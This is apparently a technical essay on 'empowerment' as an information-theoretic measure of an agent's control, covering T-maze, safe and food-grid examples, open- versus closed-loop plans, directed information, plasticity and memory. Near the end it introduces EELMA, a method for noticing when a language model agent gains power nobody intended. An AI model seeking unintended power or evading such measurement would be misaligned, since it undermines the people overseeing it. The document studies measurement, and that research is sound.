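Wilson and colleagues give the agent in the maze the true probabilities and conclude that its subjective and objective empowerment coincide. This holds if the true probability of finding cheese on the right is one half, as it was before the coin toss. After the toss, the cheese is in one particular arm, so objective empowerment at the start is log₂ 3 bits, while subjective empowerment is one bit. The definition allows both readings because, for clarity, it leaves out the state on which the probabilities depend. Subjective empowerment can also be wrong because of the agent's own beliefs, since an agent that is confident in false beliefs may think it has control that it doesn't.

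A separate distinction is between potential and actual empowerment. Potential empowerment allows any distribution of actions, as the usual formula does, while actual empowerment allows only what the agent would do given its goals. In an example Wilson and colleagues take from Polani, a footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment because they can send it in many directions. In front of an open goal, the player's actual empowerment is smaller because the wish to score leaves only one option.

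By this standard, an agent that loves cheese has zero actual empowerment in the maze both before and after it sees the cue, because it will certainly go to the cue and then to the cheese. But it knows how to get the cheese only after it sees the cue, so actual empowerment is no better than state-based empowerment at showing what the agent gained. Wilson and colleagues use subjective potential empowerment for their results.

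### When the agent can see where it is

The gain of 0.585 bits depends on the agent having only four possible observations. Heins's *Active Inference Demo* describes the maze in an earlier version of pymdp, where the agent has three sensors. They show which of four places it is in; whether it has received a reward, a loss or neither; and whether a sign points left or right. Together they have 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible readings. Wilson and colleagues report that in this version empowerment is already at its maximum at the first step.

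This is because the agent can move to any of the four places and always sees where it has ended up. Each move gives a different reading on the position sensor, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4, or two bits. Four actions can never give more than that, so the cue cannot increase it. State-based empowerment is also two bits, so the two measures do not differ. Yet at the start the agent knows no more about the cheese than it did in the smaller maze.

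The number of observations doesn't cause the problem. In Heins's version, the sign points left or right at random unless the agent is at the cue, and these random signs have no effect on empowerment. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) reports a similar result from experiments with learning agents. In a grid world with four rooms, an agent reached the same empowerment whether or not it also saw two objects moving at random. Another agent saw images of two digits and could raise or lower either digit, but chance determined which image of each digit appeared. There were 60,000² possible pairs of images, but the agent's estimated empowerment corresponded to about 100 outcomes, one for each pair of digits, because it could control only the digits.

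The position sensor causes a problem because it shows which move the agent made. In their survey, Salge and colleagues describe an extreme case, an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Each action sequence then has a different outcome, so the agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences, wherever it is. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because a being that sees and controls everything has no reason to prefer one situation to another.

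The same thing happens with the safe if the outcome variable includes the digits on its display. Each of the woman's 10,001 choices, including walking away, then leaves the display in a different state, so her empowerment is 13.3 bits both before and after she learns the combination, and it would be the same if the door couldn't open.

A display that reveals less, such as one showing only the last digit entered, can hide part of the gain. Before she knows the combination, she can produce eleven outcomes, ten digits or a blank display, so her empowerment is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Once she knows it, she can also open the door, and this twelfth outcome raises her empowerment to 3.58 bits. Learning the combination therefore adds about an eighth of a bit, compared with almost a full bit when the door is the only outcome counted.

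This matters for how Wilson and colleagues propose to use empowerment. They suggest that AI systems with zero empowerment respond only to physical constraints, those with intermediate empowerment also respond to attempts to shape their preferences, and those with maximum empowerment need social or normative guidance that engages their model of the world. An agent at the start of the maze belongs to the intermediate group if it has four observations and to the highest group if it can also see its position, even though it knows equally little about where the cheese is in both cases.

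### Counting only what the agent cares about

Wilson and colleagues suggest calculating empowerment only over the observations the agent has preferences about. In Heins's maze, that leaves the reward sensor, since the agent prefers a reward to a loss and is indifferent to its position and to the signs. They give no formula and don't test the idea, but the calculation is short. At the start, the agent can either go to an arm, where a reward and a loss are equally likely, or stay away from both, so its empowerment is one bit. After it visits the cue, its empowerment rises to 1.49 bits, given that the correct arm in this version gives a reward only 98% of the time, so the measure again shows a gain.

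The horizon still has to be long enough for empowerment to rise after the agent visits the cue. The newer maze in pymdp has five places, and an agent can move only between neighbouring ones. The arms are two moves from the start and three from the cue. With a horizon of one move, empowerment over the reward sensor is zero before and after the visit. With a horizon of three moves and fully reliable rewards, it rises from 1 to 1.585 bits.

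The suggestion makes empowerment depend on what the agent wants, but Salge and colleagues list independence from any particular task as one of the properties that empowerment should have. Suppose a burglar and a locksmith both know a safe's combination. The burglar wants the safe open, so the door counts and he has one bit of empowerment. The locksmith doesn't care whether it is open or closed, so the door doesn't count and he has zero bits, although he could open it just as easily. If he later ran short of money and began to want the safe open, his empowerment would rise even though he had learned nothing. An agent with no preferences would have no empowerment at all, whereas the original idea was that an agent without a task should keep its options open.

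Earlier work on empowerment also made such choices, however. In their 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues count only the agent's final location, and note that selecting part of the sensor input focuses empowerment on one aspect of the world. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a matrix to pick out the components that the agent seeks to control. Even with the suggestion, empowerment would not measure whether the agent gets what it prefers. Preferences decide which variable counts without ranking its values, so the agent's ability to get a shock adds as much to its empowerment as its ability to get cheese.

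A practical difficulty is that someone has to know what the agent prefers. Heins writes the preferences into his agent as numbers, 3 for a reward and −3 for a loss. Wilson and colleagues also hope to assess AI systems that don't use active inference, and those systems may not have preferences written down in this way.

Csaky calls a variable a settable distractor if an agent can control it but it has no bearing on the hidden fact that matters. The digits on the safe's display are an example. He proves that an agent maximising empowerment may choose a distractor of any size and leave a hidden fact of any size unlearned. He proposes an algorithm that tracks the agent's uncertainty about the hidden fact separately. In the maze, this uncertainty would fall by one bit at the cue whether or not the agent could see its position. But someone must first specify that the cheese's location is the fact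 that matters, so this approach also depends on a purpose.

### Beliefs set by hand

Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the maze, so their figures follow from the definition of empowerment and readers can check them by hand. The figures show that information can raise belief-state empowerment when the agent's beliefs are correct and the outcome variable allows an increase, but not how an agent would come to have such beliefs or how often exploring helps in more complicated environments.

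Heins's tutorial includes a run in which a simulated agent updates its own beliefs. The agent goes to the cue, then to the left arm, where it finds the reward. But Heins also gave his agent the true probabilities, and he didn't calculate its empowerment. The newer pymdp tutorial has agents that must learn the probabilities of a noisy maze, some starting from mistaken assumptions. A stronger test would calculate the empowerment of such agents as they learn and compare it with how often they reach the cheese.

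Wilson and colleagues also conclude more broadly that an agent that minimises free energy needs no separate drive towards empowerment, because it already seeks accurate beliefs and preserves its capacity to form them. A small change to their maze gives a counterexample. Suppose the cue's location is also a trap that the agent can never leave. Because the agent plans only one step ahead, the cue still offers it the same bit of information, so it makes the same choice as before and learns where the cheese is but cannot reach it.

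## Seeking information: an agent with two uncertain food sources

The agent that Wilson and colleagues placed in the T-maze went to the cue because its score rewards learning. An agent that only seeks high belief-state empowerment would go there too, if it always chose the move that it expected to leave it with the most empowerment. Its empowerment would be zero bits in an arm and 1.585 bits at the cue. This choice is easy because the arms are traps. But suppose the agent can also wait, which leaves it where it is and shows it nothing. With this fourth action, its empowerment is 1.585 bits if it waits at the start and 2 bits if it goes to the cue and sees the sign. It therefore still goes to the cue, even though it gains only knowledge there.

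The cue is only one move away, but an agent may have to travel further to learn something. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put an empowerment-maximising agent in a world where it must walk to a food source to find out whether there is any food. They compared it with two agents that follow other principles.

### Food in opposite corners

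The world is a 5-by-5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. At each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put. It always knows its position and its energy, which can't exceed 30. Each step uses one unit of energy, and a source that holds food gives 15. When its energy reaches zero, the agent dies and can't move again. It sees whether a source holds food only when it stands on that source. Anywhere else, its reading for the source is random, with "food" and "no food" equally likely.

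At each step, a full food source stays full with probability 0.8, and an empty one refills with probability 0.2. If the agent believes a source holds food with probability b and doesn't look, its belief one step later is 0.2 + 0.6b. After the agent walks away from a full source, its belief that the source holds food falls to 0.54 in five steps and 0.51 in eight, the time it takes to walk to the other source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote rounded the agent's beliefs to multiples of 0.1 to keep the calculation manageable.

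They also ran a version in which the agent's visits are supposed to affect how quickly food runs out. But with the parameters they list, a full source empties with probability 0.2 whether or not the agent is on it, which would make the two versions identical.

The agent's belief-state empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of five actions to the agent's observation after the last one, which consists of its position, energy and two food readings. The agent can choose from five actions at each step, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences.

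### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

For the safe and the T-maze, a short calculation was enough to find the best distribution of actions. With 3,125 inputs and noisy outcomes, one needs a general method, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used the standard one, which Blahut and Arimoto published in 1972. Naiss and Permuter (2010), in *Extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for maximizing directed information*, explain that it alternates between two easier problems. Given a distribution of actions, it finds the best way to guess the action from the outcome. Given those guesses, it finds the best distribution of actions. Together the two steps amount to the update

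p_new(a) ∝ p(a) · 2^D(a), where D(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

Here D(a) measures how much the outcomes of action a differ from the average outcome. Probability shifts from actions that duplicate others to actions with distinctive outcomes.

For example, if the agent at the start of the T-maze chooses evenly among Left, Right and Cue, D is 0.585 for each arm and 1.585 for the cue. The update multiplies the probability of each arm by 1.5 and that of the cue by 3. After rescaling, each arm has probability 1/4 and the cue has 1/2. D is now 1 for all three actions, so further updates change nothing. The capacity always lies between the average D and the largest D. Both are now 1, so the capacity is one bit.

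In the food world, the algorithm took about 50 rounds to settle for each combination of position, energy and belief.

### Three agents compared

The maximum occupancy agent tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. It has no preference for food, but a dead agent has only one action left, so it has to stay alive. The active inference agent prefers all living states equally and strongly disfavours death. Its score is also better in places where observations are unambiguous, which in this world are the food sources. A setting called the inverse temperature controls how strictly it picks the action with the best score, and at low values it acts more randomly.

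The maximum occupancy agent visited both food sources in 94% of runs. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with an active inference agent at an inverse temperature of 0.8, a setting at which the two agents lived for similar lengths of time and chose their actions about equally randomly. The maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, and the active inference agent made 3.8. The maximum occupancy agent also spent less of its time on a source (26% vs. 41%) and more of its time two or more steps from the nearest source (42% vs. 22%).

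When it chose actions less randomly, the active inference agent mostly stopped travelling. At an inverse temperature of 2.5, it reached the second source in only 5% of runs. At 10, it spent 99.8% of its time on one source and survived for 4,883 steps on average, compared with 539 at 0.5.

The empowerment agent reached a food source and then explored only a little around it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote call this behaviour qualitatively similar to active inference.

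The active inference agent also stayed near one source, although its score favours informative places, so staying there doesn't show that an agent is indifferent to information. In this world, the agent looks for food in the same place where it eats. The two sources fill and empty independently, so the agent learns nothing about one by looking at the other, and what it learns at one source is out of date by the time it reaches the other. Unlike the T-maze, this grid has no cue that is worth visiting only for the information it gives. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an empowerment agent would go out of its way for such a cue.

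### The short horizon

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute the empowerment agent's behaviour to its five-step horizon, which prevents it from evaluating distant alternatives. The geometry of the grid supports this explanation. A cell that is d moves from one source is 8 − d moves from the other, so an agent within two moves of one source can't reach the other in five. Its beliefs about the distant source then have no effect on its empowerment.

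They also say that a horizon of ten would let the agent take the other source into account, but would require much more computation than the other two methods. Those methods discount each further step by a factor of 0.99, which gives them an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The comparison is therefore partly between agents that look about 100 steps ahead and one that looks five, and the difference in trips between sources may be due as much to these different horizons as to what each agent maximises.

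### Plans that ignore what the agent sees

The formula for the agent's empowerment is also open-loop, and a longer horizon would not change that. After each real move, the agent updates its beliefs with what it sees and recalculates its empowerment. But within each imagined sequence of actions, its belief about the food drifts towards one half, and observations along the way neither correct this belief nor alter the next action. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that empowerment considers all possible future trajectories, not a single realised one, but a closed-loop calculation also considers them all and lets the agent respond differently in each.

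This matters even close to a single source. Suppose the agent is on a source it can see is empty, and it wants to eat exactly once in five moves. It eats whenever it is on a full source, so if it stays for a fixed number of steps it may eat several times or not at all. Its best open-loop plan is to leave and return on the fifth move, when the source holds food with probability 0.46. If it can respond to what it sees, it can wait for food to appear and then step away. That works unless the source stays empty for all five steps, so its attainment is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

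With a horizon of ten, the calculation would therefore include the far corner as a place to eat. But it would give the visit no credit for what the agent might learn, because nothing the agent saw there could change the rest of the imagined sequence.

### Looking first and then choosing

The T-maze shows the difference more simply. The agent takes two actions, and the outcome variable is only the final observation. The table lists what each plan leads to.

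| Plan | Final observation | Available to |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm, then do anything | cheese or shock, 1/2 each | both |
| Cue, then Left | cheese or shock, 1/2 each | both |
| Cue, then Right | cheese or shock, 1/2 each | both |
| Cue, then Cue | sign pointing left or right, 1/2 each | both |
| Cue, then the arm the sign points to | cheese | closed-loop agent only |
| Cue, then the other arm | shock | closed-loop agent only |

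An open-loop agent can go to the cue, but it has already chosen its second action, so it can't use what it sees there. It has only two distinguishable kinds of plan, those that end in an arm and the one that ends at the cue. Its empowerment is therefore one bit, the same as with a single action.

A closed-loop agent can read the sign and then choose to bring about cheese, shock or another look at the sign, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Mixed plans, such as going to the cheese if the sign points left and staying at the sign if it points right, do not increase the capacity.

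State-based empowerment over the same two steps is also 1.585 bits, so ignorance doesn't lower the empowerment of a closed-loop agent that has time to visit the cue. As with the person who has the safe's combination on a piece of paper, the agent's empowerment at the start already accounts for information it can obtain in time, so seeing the cue doesn't raise it. Learning the answer still raises empowerment if the cue is too far away to visit within the horizon, or if someone tells the agent the answer when it has time for only one action.

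This changes how far an agent would go to learn something. Suppose the cue is two moves away, and the agent compares only the positions it could reach with its next move. Under open-loop empowerment, the cue adds no value to a step towards it, because a sequence of actions fixed in advance can't depend on what the cue shows. Under closed-loop empowerment with a long enough horizon, the cue does add value to that step. Open-loop empowerment can still make an agent look at something beside it, as in the original maze, but doesn't lead it towards information further away.

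### Directed information

Once actions can depend on observations, mutual information no longer measures control. Suppose a lamp is randomly lit or dark at each step, with equal probability, and its two buttons are disconnected. A man presses the left button if the lamp was lit at the previous step and the right button if it was dark. After three steps, his presses share two bits of mutual information with the lamp's states, although he controls nothing, because the lamp influences his presses and mutual information reflects influence in both directions.

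Directed information counts only one direction. Massey introduced it in 1990 for communication channels with feedback, where the sender can see what has arrived so far. From actions to observations, it is

I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions up to step t reveal about the observation at that step, beyond what earlier observations revealed. For the man with the lamp, every term is zero because his presses only repeat what the lamp has already shown.

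*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) credits Capdepuy (2011) with bringing this quantity into empowerment. In his definition, an agent's empowerment is based on the directed information from its actions to its observations, and the agent may respond to what it observes. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) generalised the definition so that the actions and observations can come from different periods. They call the directed information in the opposite direction, from observations to actions, plasticity. An agent that reads the sign and follows it to the cheese has one bit of plasticity in the maze, while an open-loop agent has none.

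Directed information counts every observation as part of the outcome, including the sign. If the closed-loop agent visits the cue with probability x, its first action conveys h(x) bits. When it visits the cue, its second action can convey another log₂ 3 bits. The total, h(x) + x log₂ 3, reaches its maximum of two bits at x = 3/4.

An open-loop agent also gets two bits when the outcome is the whole sequence of observations. Someone who sees a sign pointing right and then a shock can tell that the agent went left, even though the agent ignored the sign. So all four kinds of open-loop plan are distinguishable: entering an arm immediately, cue then Left, cue then Right, and cue twice. The measure then doesn't show the advantage of looking before choosing. A closed-loop measure shows this advantage only if its outcome variable leaves out the observations that guided the choice. A similar problem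 arises when an agent's memory is part of the outcome.

### Definitions from late 2026

Recent definitions differ on this point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define closed-loop empowerment as the maximum directed information from a person's actions to the whole trajectory of states, over all policies that may depend on what has happened so far. They note that this is always at least as large as open-loop empowerment over the final state, and it can be much larger. On Klyubin and colleagues' endless grid, each of the 3,125 five-step sequences traces a different path, so the figure rises from 5.93 bits to 11.6. Part of that increase comes from counting different routes to the same cell. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues needed a generous measure of influence because they use empowerment as an upper bound on other quantities.

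In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), the channel's input is instead a skill, meaning a policy that chooses each action in response to the current state. The outcome is a single state at a random later time, and a discount factor determines how late this tends to be. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information between the choice of skill and that state. Ordinary mutual information is enough because the agent picks the skill at the start and keeps it, even though the skill's actions respond to events.

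If the random time were fixed at two steps and the state were replaced by the final observation, "read the sign and go to the cheese" would be one skill and "read the sign and go to the shock" another. This version gives 1.585 bits in the maze, compared with one bit for open-loop plans. But using it there requires letting skills depend on past observations and beliefs, because both definitions assume that the agent sees the full state. When it does, feedback helps the agent correct for chance events as they happen, such as a slip on ice, but there are no hidden facts to look up.

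Many working systems still use open-loop plans. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes how standard controllers use one distribution of actions to calculate empowerment, by probing imagined open-loop sequences, and another to decide what to do. It proposes combining the two.

### The cost of computing empowerment

In the food world, a living agent can be in any of 25 cells, at 30 levels of energy, with 11 × 11 combinations of beliefs, for a total of 90,750 situations. The open-loop calculation runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm separately for each one. It evaluates about 284 million action sequences at horizon five, and would have to evaluate almost 900 billion at horizon ten. The other two agents avoid this growth because they can calculate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that may follow it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that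 their empowerment has no such step-by-step form.

Exact closed-loop empowerment over the final observation is even harder to compute, because a plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have made. With five actions, two possible observations and five steps, a plan must cover 31 decision points, so there are 5³¹ plans, or about 5 × 10²¹.

When the outcome is the whole sequence of observations, one doesn't need to list these plans. Naiss and Permuter extended the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to channels with feedback by adding a loop that improves the last choice first and works backwards. For n steps, each round takes on the order of n² times as many operations as the ordinary algorithm does for the same channel without feedback, or 25 times as many at horizon five. Adding a step increases the work more, multiplying it by the number of actions times the number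 of observations. If the agent sees the full state, the calculation takes much less work, because one can solve a small capacity problem for each state and work back from the final step, as in the two-bit calculation for the maze. In their simulations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a horizon of one, where open-loop and closed-loop plans are the same, and calculated exact capacities for 50,000 randomly generated states with eight actions each.

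For large worlds, researchers estimate empowerment from experience. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, train a set of skills together with a classifier that predicts the skill from the states it leads to. The better its predictions, the more information the skills must convey about the future. This gives a lower bound on closed-loop empowerment, apart from errors in the learned estimates. A separate policy then learns to move to states where the estimate is high.

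Ji and colleagues tested this method in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the agent sees only part of the world. After a billion steps, their agents unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no external reward. The agents gathered materials, made tools and built shelters. The researchers counted only the agent's inventory as the outcome, because control over its health or hunger would have included the ability to harm itself.

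The estimate depends on which skills the agents have learned. In principle, a skill could consist of looking something up and acting on the result, but the estimate would not count an agent's ability to do this until training had produced such a skill.

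## Memory: whether stored information should count as an outcome

An agent that reads a sign and then acts on it has to remember what it read, at least for a moment. This suggests a simple fix for state-based empowerment, which is to include the agent's memory in the state. The measure misses what the woman at the safe has learned because the state describes the safe but not her mind. If her memory were included, learning the combination would change the state used in the formula.

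The basic model of an agent in Salge and colleagues' survey has four variables: the state of the environment R, the sensor reading S, the memory M and the action A. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on its sensor reading and its memory. The action changes the environment, which produces the next sensor reading, and the agent can store some of what it senses in memory. A calculation of empowerment could include memory as part of the agent's starting state or as part of the outcome.

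### Memory in the starting state

Let the starting state consist of r, the state of the safe, and m, what the woman remembers. Her empowerment is then

E(r, m) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r, m)

In the model, memory affects the environment only through the action. For any given code she enters, whether the safe opens doesn't depend on what she remembers, so p(s | a, r, m) = p(s | a, r) and E(r, m) = E(r). Her empowerment is one bit whether she remembers the combination or has forgotten it.

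Salge and colleagues explain that the maximisation treats the agent as free to act and "not bound by possible behaviour strategy p(a|s,m)". The calculation therefore leaves out the only way the woman's memory could affect the safe. If the combination is 4071, the maximisation assigns half the probability to entering 4071 and half to walking away, even if she has no reason to prefer 4071 to any other code.

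Restricting the maximisation to actions she has some reason to choose would not help, because she might well enter 4071 as a guess, so the restriction rules out no particular code. Unless she knows the combination, though, she can't make her choice depend on it.

Memory does make a difference if it replaces the true state in the formula. Salge and colleagues allow this, since an agent can use its memory to recognise its context. The formula then becomes

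E(m) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | m)

This is belief-state empowerment, with her beliefs based on the evidence about the safe in her memory. The outcome is still only whether the safe is open.

### A blank notebook

The definition of empowerment allows a researcher to count memory as an outcome too. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a matrix to select the outcome variable, and including a notebook only requires adding rows to that matrix.

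Suppose a prisoner can do nothing except write in an electronic notebook that holds 1,000 bits. If he has time to fill it, he can put it in any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so his empowerment is 1,000 bits. The woman who knows the combination has one bit of empowerment over the safe. An agent on Klyubin and colleagues' endless grid would need more than 10¹⁵⁰ steps to have 1,000 bits of empowerment over its position.

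The prisoner's 1,000 bits are the storage capacity of his notebook. Engineers also treat storage as communication from a writer to a later reader. Keshet, Steinberg and Merhav, in *Channel Coding in the Presence of Side Information*, describe a computer memory with defective cells as a channel of this kind. The capacity measures how much the writer can store, whether useful facts or nonsense, so the notebook is a settable distractor in Csaky's terms.

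Learning can even lower measured empowerment. Suppose the prisoner fills the notebook with the combinations of 71 safes, at 14 bits each, and locks the entries so that he can't overwrite them. Only six bits remain free, so his empowerment over the notebook falls from 1,000 bits to six, although he could now open all 71 safes if someone released him and gave him one attempt at each. If he leaves the entries unlocked, his empowerment over the notebook stays at 1,000 bits whatever it contains.

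When an agent learns, information flows from the world into its memory. Empowerment over memory instead measures how much the agent's actions can determine what that memory contains. For example, suppose a woman can only listen to the former owner of the safe or cover her ears. If she listens, 13.29 bits about the combination enter her memory. But her choice determines only whether she remembers a code, so the capacity from her actions to her memory is one bit, and would be even if the combination had 40 digits.

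### The maze with a remembered sign

The two-step maze of Wilson and colleagues shows what happens when memory holds something useful. Let the outcome consist of the agent's final observation and its memory of the first one. This is the same as counting the whole sequence of observations, which gives open-loop and closed-loop agents two bits each. The table lists the outcomes of the open-loop plans:

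| Plan | Memory and final observation, each pair with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|
| Enter an arm | cheese, cheese; or shock, shock |
| Cue, then Left | sign left, cheese; or sign right, shock |
| Cue, then Right | sign left, shock; or sign right, cheese |
| Cue, then Cue | sign left, sign left; or sign right, sign right |

No pair of observations appears in more than one row, so the outcome always identifies the plan.

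The closed-loop agent has an advantage of 0.585 bits when only the final observation counts as the outcome. Including the remembered sign removes this advantage, although the closed-loop agent is still the only one that can be sure of getting the cheese.

The open-loop agent gains one bit because the sign in its memory helps someone interpret the outcome afterwards. Erasing the memory just after the agent entered the arm would bring its empowerment back down to one bit, even though the agent would already have acted.

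Salge and colleagues mention a variant called interleaved empowerment, in which the outcome includes sensor readings from before some of the actions. They call its interpretation subtle because the outcome then partly reflects the agent's action history. Remembering the sign has the same effect. Including the agent's beliefs in the outcome would also have this effect in the food world of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote. After the agent leaves a full food source, its belief that the source holds food fades at a known rate, so the belief would partly indicate how long ago the agent was there.

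### Information at the sender and at the receiver

Some channels behave differently depending on a varying state. Information theory has long distinguished between a sender who knows that state before choosing an input and a receiver who knows it when interpreting the output. Shannon (1958), in *Channels with Side Information at the Transmitter*, dealt with a sender who knows the state. As Keshet and colleagues describe his solution, it replaces the channel's inputs with strategies, each a rule that specifies an input for every state. "Go to the arm with the cheese" is one such strategy. A device takes the strategy and the current state and produces the actual input, here Left or Right.

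A receiver who knows the state needs no strategies. TU Berlin's *Channels with State Known at the Decoder* explains that the receiver simply treats the state as an additional observation. If X is the input, Y the output and Z the state, the capacity is

max over p(x) of I(X; Y, Z)

This formula gives empowerment when the outcome includes memory, where Z is the remembered sign. The sender still chooses without knowing the state.

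*Duality Between Channel Capacity and Rate Distortion With Two-Sided State Information* (Cover and Chiang, 2002) covers all four cases: neither side knows the state, only the sender does, only the receiver does, or both do. Cover and Chiang's sender also knows future states, while Shannon's knows only past and present ones, but this doesn't change the figures below. The table applies the four cases to the choice between the two arms of the maze and to the safe with one attempt.

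| Who knows the state | Two arms (bits) | Chance of cheese | Safe (bits) | Chance of opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Receiver only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 |
| Sender only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the two arms, information at the receiver raises the capacity as much as information at the sender, but it doesn't help an agent that wants cheese. With the safe, information at the receiver adds very little even to the capacity, because someone who knows the combination and sees a closed safe can conclude only that the woman did not enter the one correct code. The amount of undeserved credit an agent gets when its memory counts as part of the outcome therefore depends on the task.

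The last row corresponds to average state-based empowerment. Cover and Chiang find the capacity for each state separately and average the results, which amounts to assuming that both the sender and the receiver know the state. If an agent doesn't know the state, this calculation treats it as though it did, as both sender and receiver.

In the maze, the agent's memory of the sign is information at the sender when the agent chooses an arm, and information at the receiver when someone examines the outcome. Measuring what the memory contributes to the agent's control requires letting the agent's actions depend on the memory and leaving the memory out of the outcome.

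### Plasticity as the missing half

If empowerment measures only the influence of actions on the world, a second measure could cover the influence of the world on the agent. One candidate is plasticity, the directed information from observations to actions. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues define it relative to a set of environments, as

max over environments of I(O → A)

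Plasticity is positive if and only if, at some step, adding an observation improves a prediction of the agent's action that already uses its earlier actions and any observations from before the chosen period.

Abel and colleagues treat the agent and the environment as the same kind of object, a rule that turns the history so far into the next signal, so the plasticity of each equals the empowerment of the other. When two people play poker, for example, each player's plasticity equals the other's empowerment.

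They also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period limit each other. Their sum cannot exceed the maximum possible entropy of the agent's observations in that period, or that of its actions. This follows from a conservation law, under which the information shared between actions and observations equals the flow from actions to observations plus the flow from observations to actions.

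They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, while in the rightmost room the lever controls the light completely. The mouse can receive more new information towards the left and has more control towards the right.

In this theorem, however, empowerment is the influence of a particular agent in a particular environment, not a capacity. It is close to what Wilson and colleagues call actual empowerment. If an agent in the two-step maze always visits the cue before entering an arm, and follows the sign with probability f, its plasticity is 1 − h(f) bits and its actual empowerment is h(f) bits, where h is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event.

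| How often it follows the sign | Chance of cheese | Actual empowerment (bits) | Plasticity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Three times in four | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent that always follows the sign has no actual empowerment, because anyone who has seen the sign can predict that the agent will get cheese. An agent that ignores the sign and tosses a coin has one bit of actual empowerment. Both agents could have followed the same plans, so they have the same capacity. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an agent gives up power by learning.

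Plasticity doesn't measure what empowerment misses either. The agent that always goes the wrong way has as much plasticity as the one that always gets the cheese, because both respond fully to the sign. Plasticity is also defined in terms of actions, so a woman who has heard the combination but done nothing with it shows none. If she enters it, she shows 13.29 bits, even if the keypad is unpowered.

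Abel and colleagues mention a variant that measures the flow from observations to the agent's internal state, including its memory, and leave it for future work. This variant would register the safe's combination as soon as she heard it, but it would also register 13.29 bits if she memorised a random four-digit number from a lottery ticket. Counting only facts that change what her actions do would exclude the lottery number. The result would still measure information rather than power, since the first three digits of the combination give her almost ten bits but hardly help her open the safe in one attempt.

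Fixed facts cause a further difficulty. Abel and colleagues show that plasticity is zero in any deterministic environment, because the agent's actions fully determine its observations. One example is a safe with a fixed combination and an owner who always states it correctly. Using a set of 10,000 such environments, one for each combination, doesn't help, because the plasticity for the set is the maximum of the individual values, which are all zero. For plasticity to be above zero, the combination has to be drawn at random within a single environment. Abel and colleagues suggest that a variant based on beliefs or memory would overcome this, since an agent with limited memory may find even a deterministic environment unpredictable.

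### The objection that memory is physical

Someone might object that learning does change the state of the world. Hearing the combination from the former owner changes the woman's brain, which a complete physical description would include. State-based empowerment calculated from that description should therefore reflect what she has learned.

Her state-based empowerment stays the same even though her brain changes. The calculation for the starting state is the same whether m stands for an abstract record or the arrangement of her neurons. Salge and colleagues determine an action's effects by intervention, a method they take from Judea Pearl's work on causation. They set the action from outside, as an experimenter would, and work out what follows. This removes her brain's influence on what her fingers do, which is how the change would have mattered.

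The objection does succeed if we redraw the boundary between the agent and the world. Suppose the inputs are two aims, "open the safe" and "leave it closed", and her brain and fingers are part of the channel that turns an aim into an outcome. Before she hears the combination, aiming to open the safe leads to a random guess, and the capacity is 0.00005 bits. Afterwards it leads to the right code, and the capacity is one bit. Her brain now acts as Shannon's device, which turns a strategy into an input. But someone has to decide which aims to include and work out how she would pursue each one, so the measure becomes more like attainment and less like the original count of what her actions could do.

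An agent's physical memory also limits which plans it can follow. Abel and colleagues note that restricting an agent's memory reduces its empowerment, because the maximisation then covers fewer ways of responding to events. In a maze with the cue one move behind the start and the arms two moves ahead, an agent with four moves has just enough to visit the cue, walk back and enter an arm. The outcome is whether it ends with cheese, a shock or neither. The cue is out of sight by the time the agent has to choose an arm. Its closed-loop empowerment is 1.585 bits if it can remember the cue and one bit if it can't. An agent that can remember has the extra 0.585 bits at the start, before it has seen the cue, because they come from its ability to remember rather than from anything it has learned. Researchers can test for a similar effect in language model agents by taking away their memory.

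## Credentials: a language model agent that finds a password

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of its situation and writes its next action as text. It may browse websites, run commands or operate other software. If the agent finds a password on one page and has to type it on another, it must remember the password in between.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner set an agent this task in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (first released in 2025 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026). Their method, EELMA, uses records of an agent's behaviour to estimate how much its actions influence later states. Song developed it at MATS, a research training programme in AI alignment. MATS's project page, *EELMA* (2025), presents the method as a way to notice when an agent is gaining power nobody intended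 it to have.

### Influence under the agent's own behaviour

EELMA doesn't estimate a capacity. It estimates effective empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state when the agent behaves as it normally does:

E_eff(s) = I(A; S₊ | s), with A drawn from the agent's own policy

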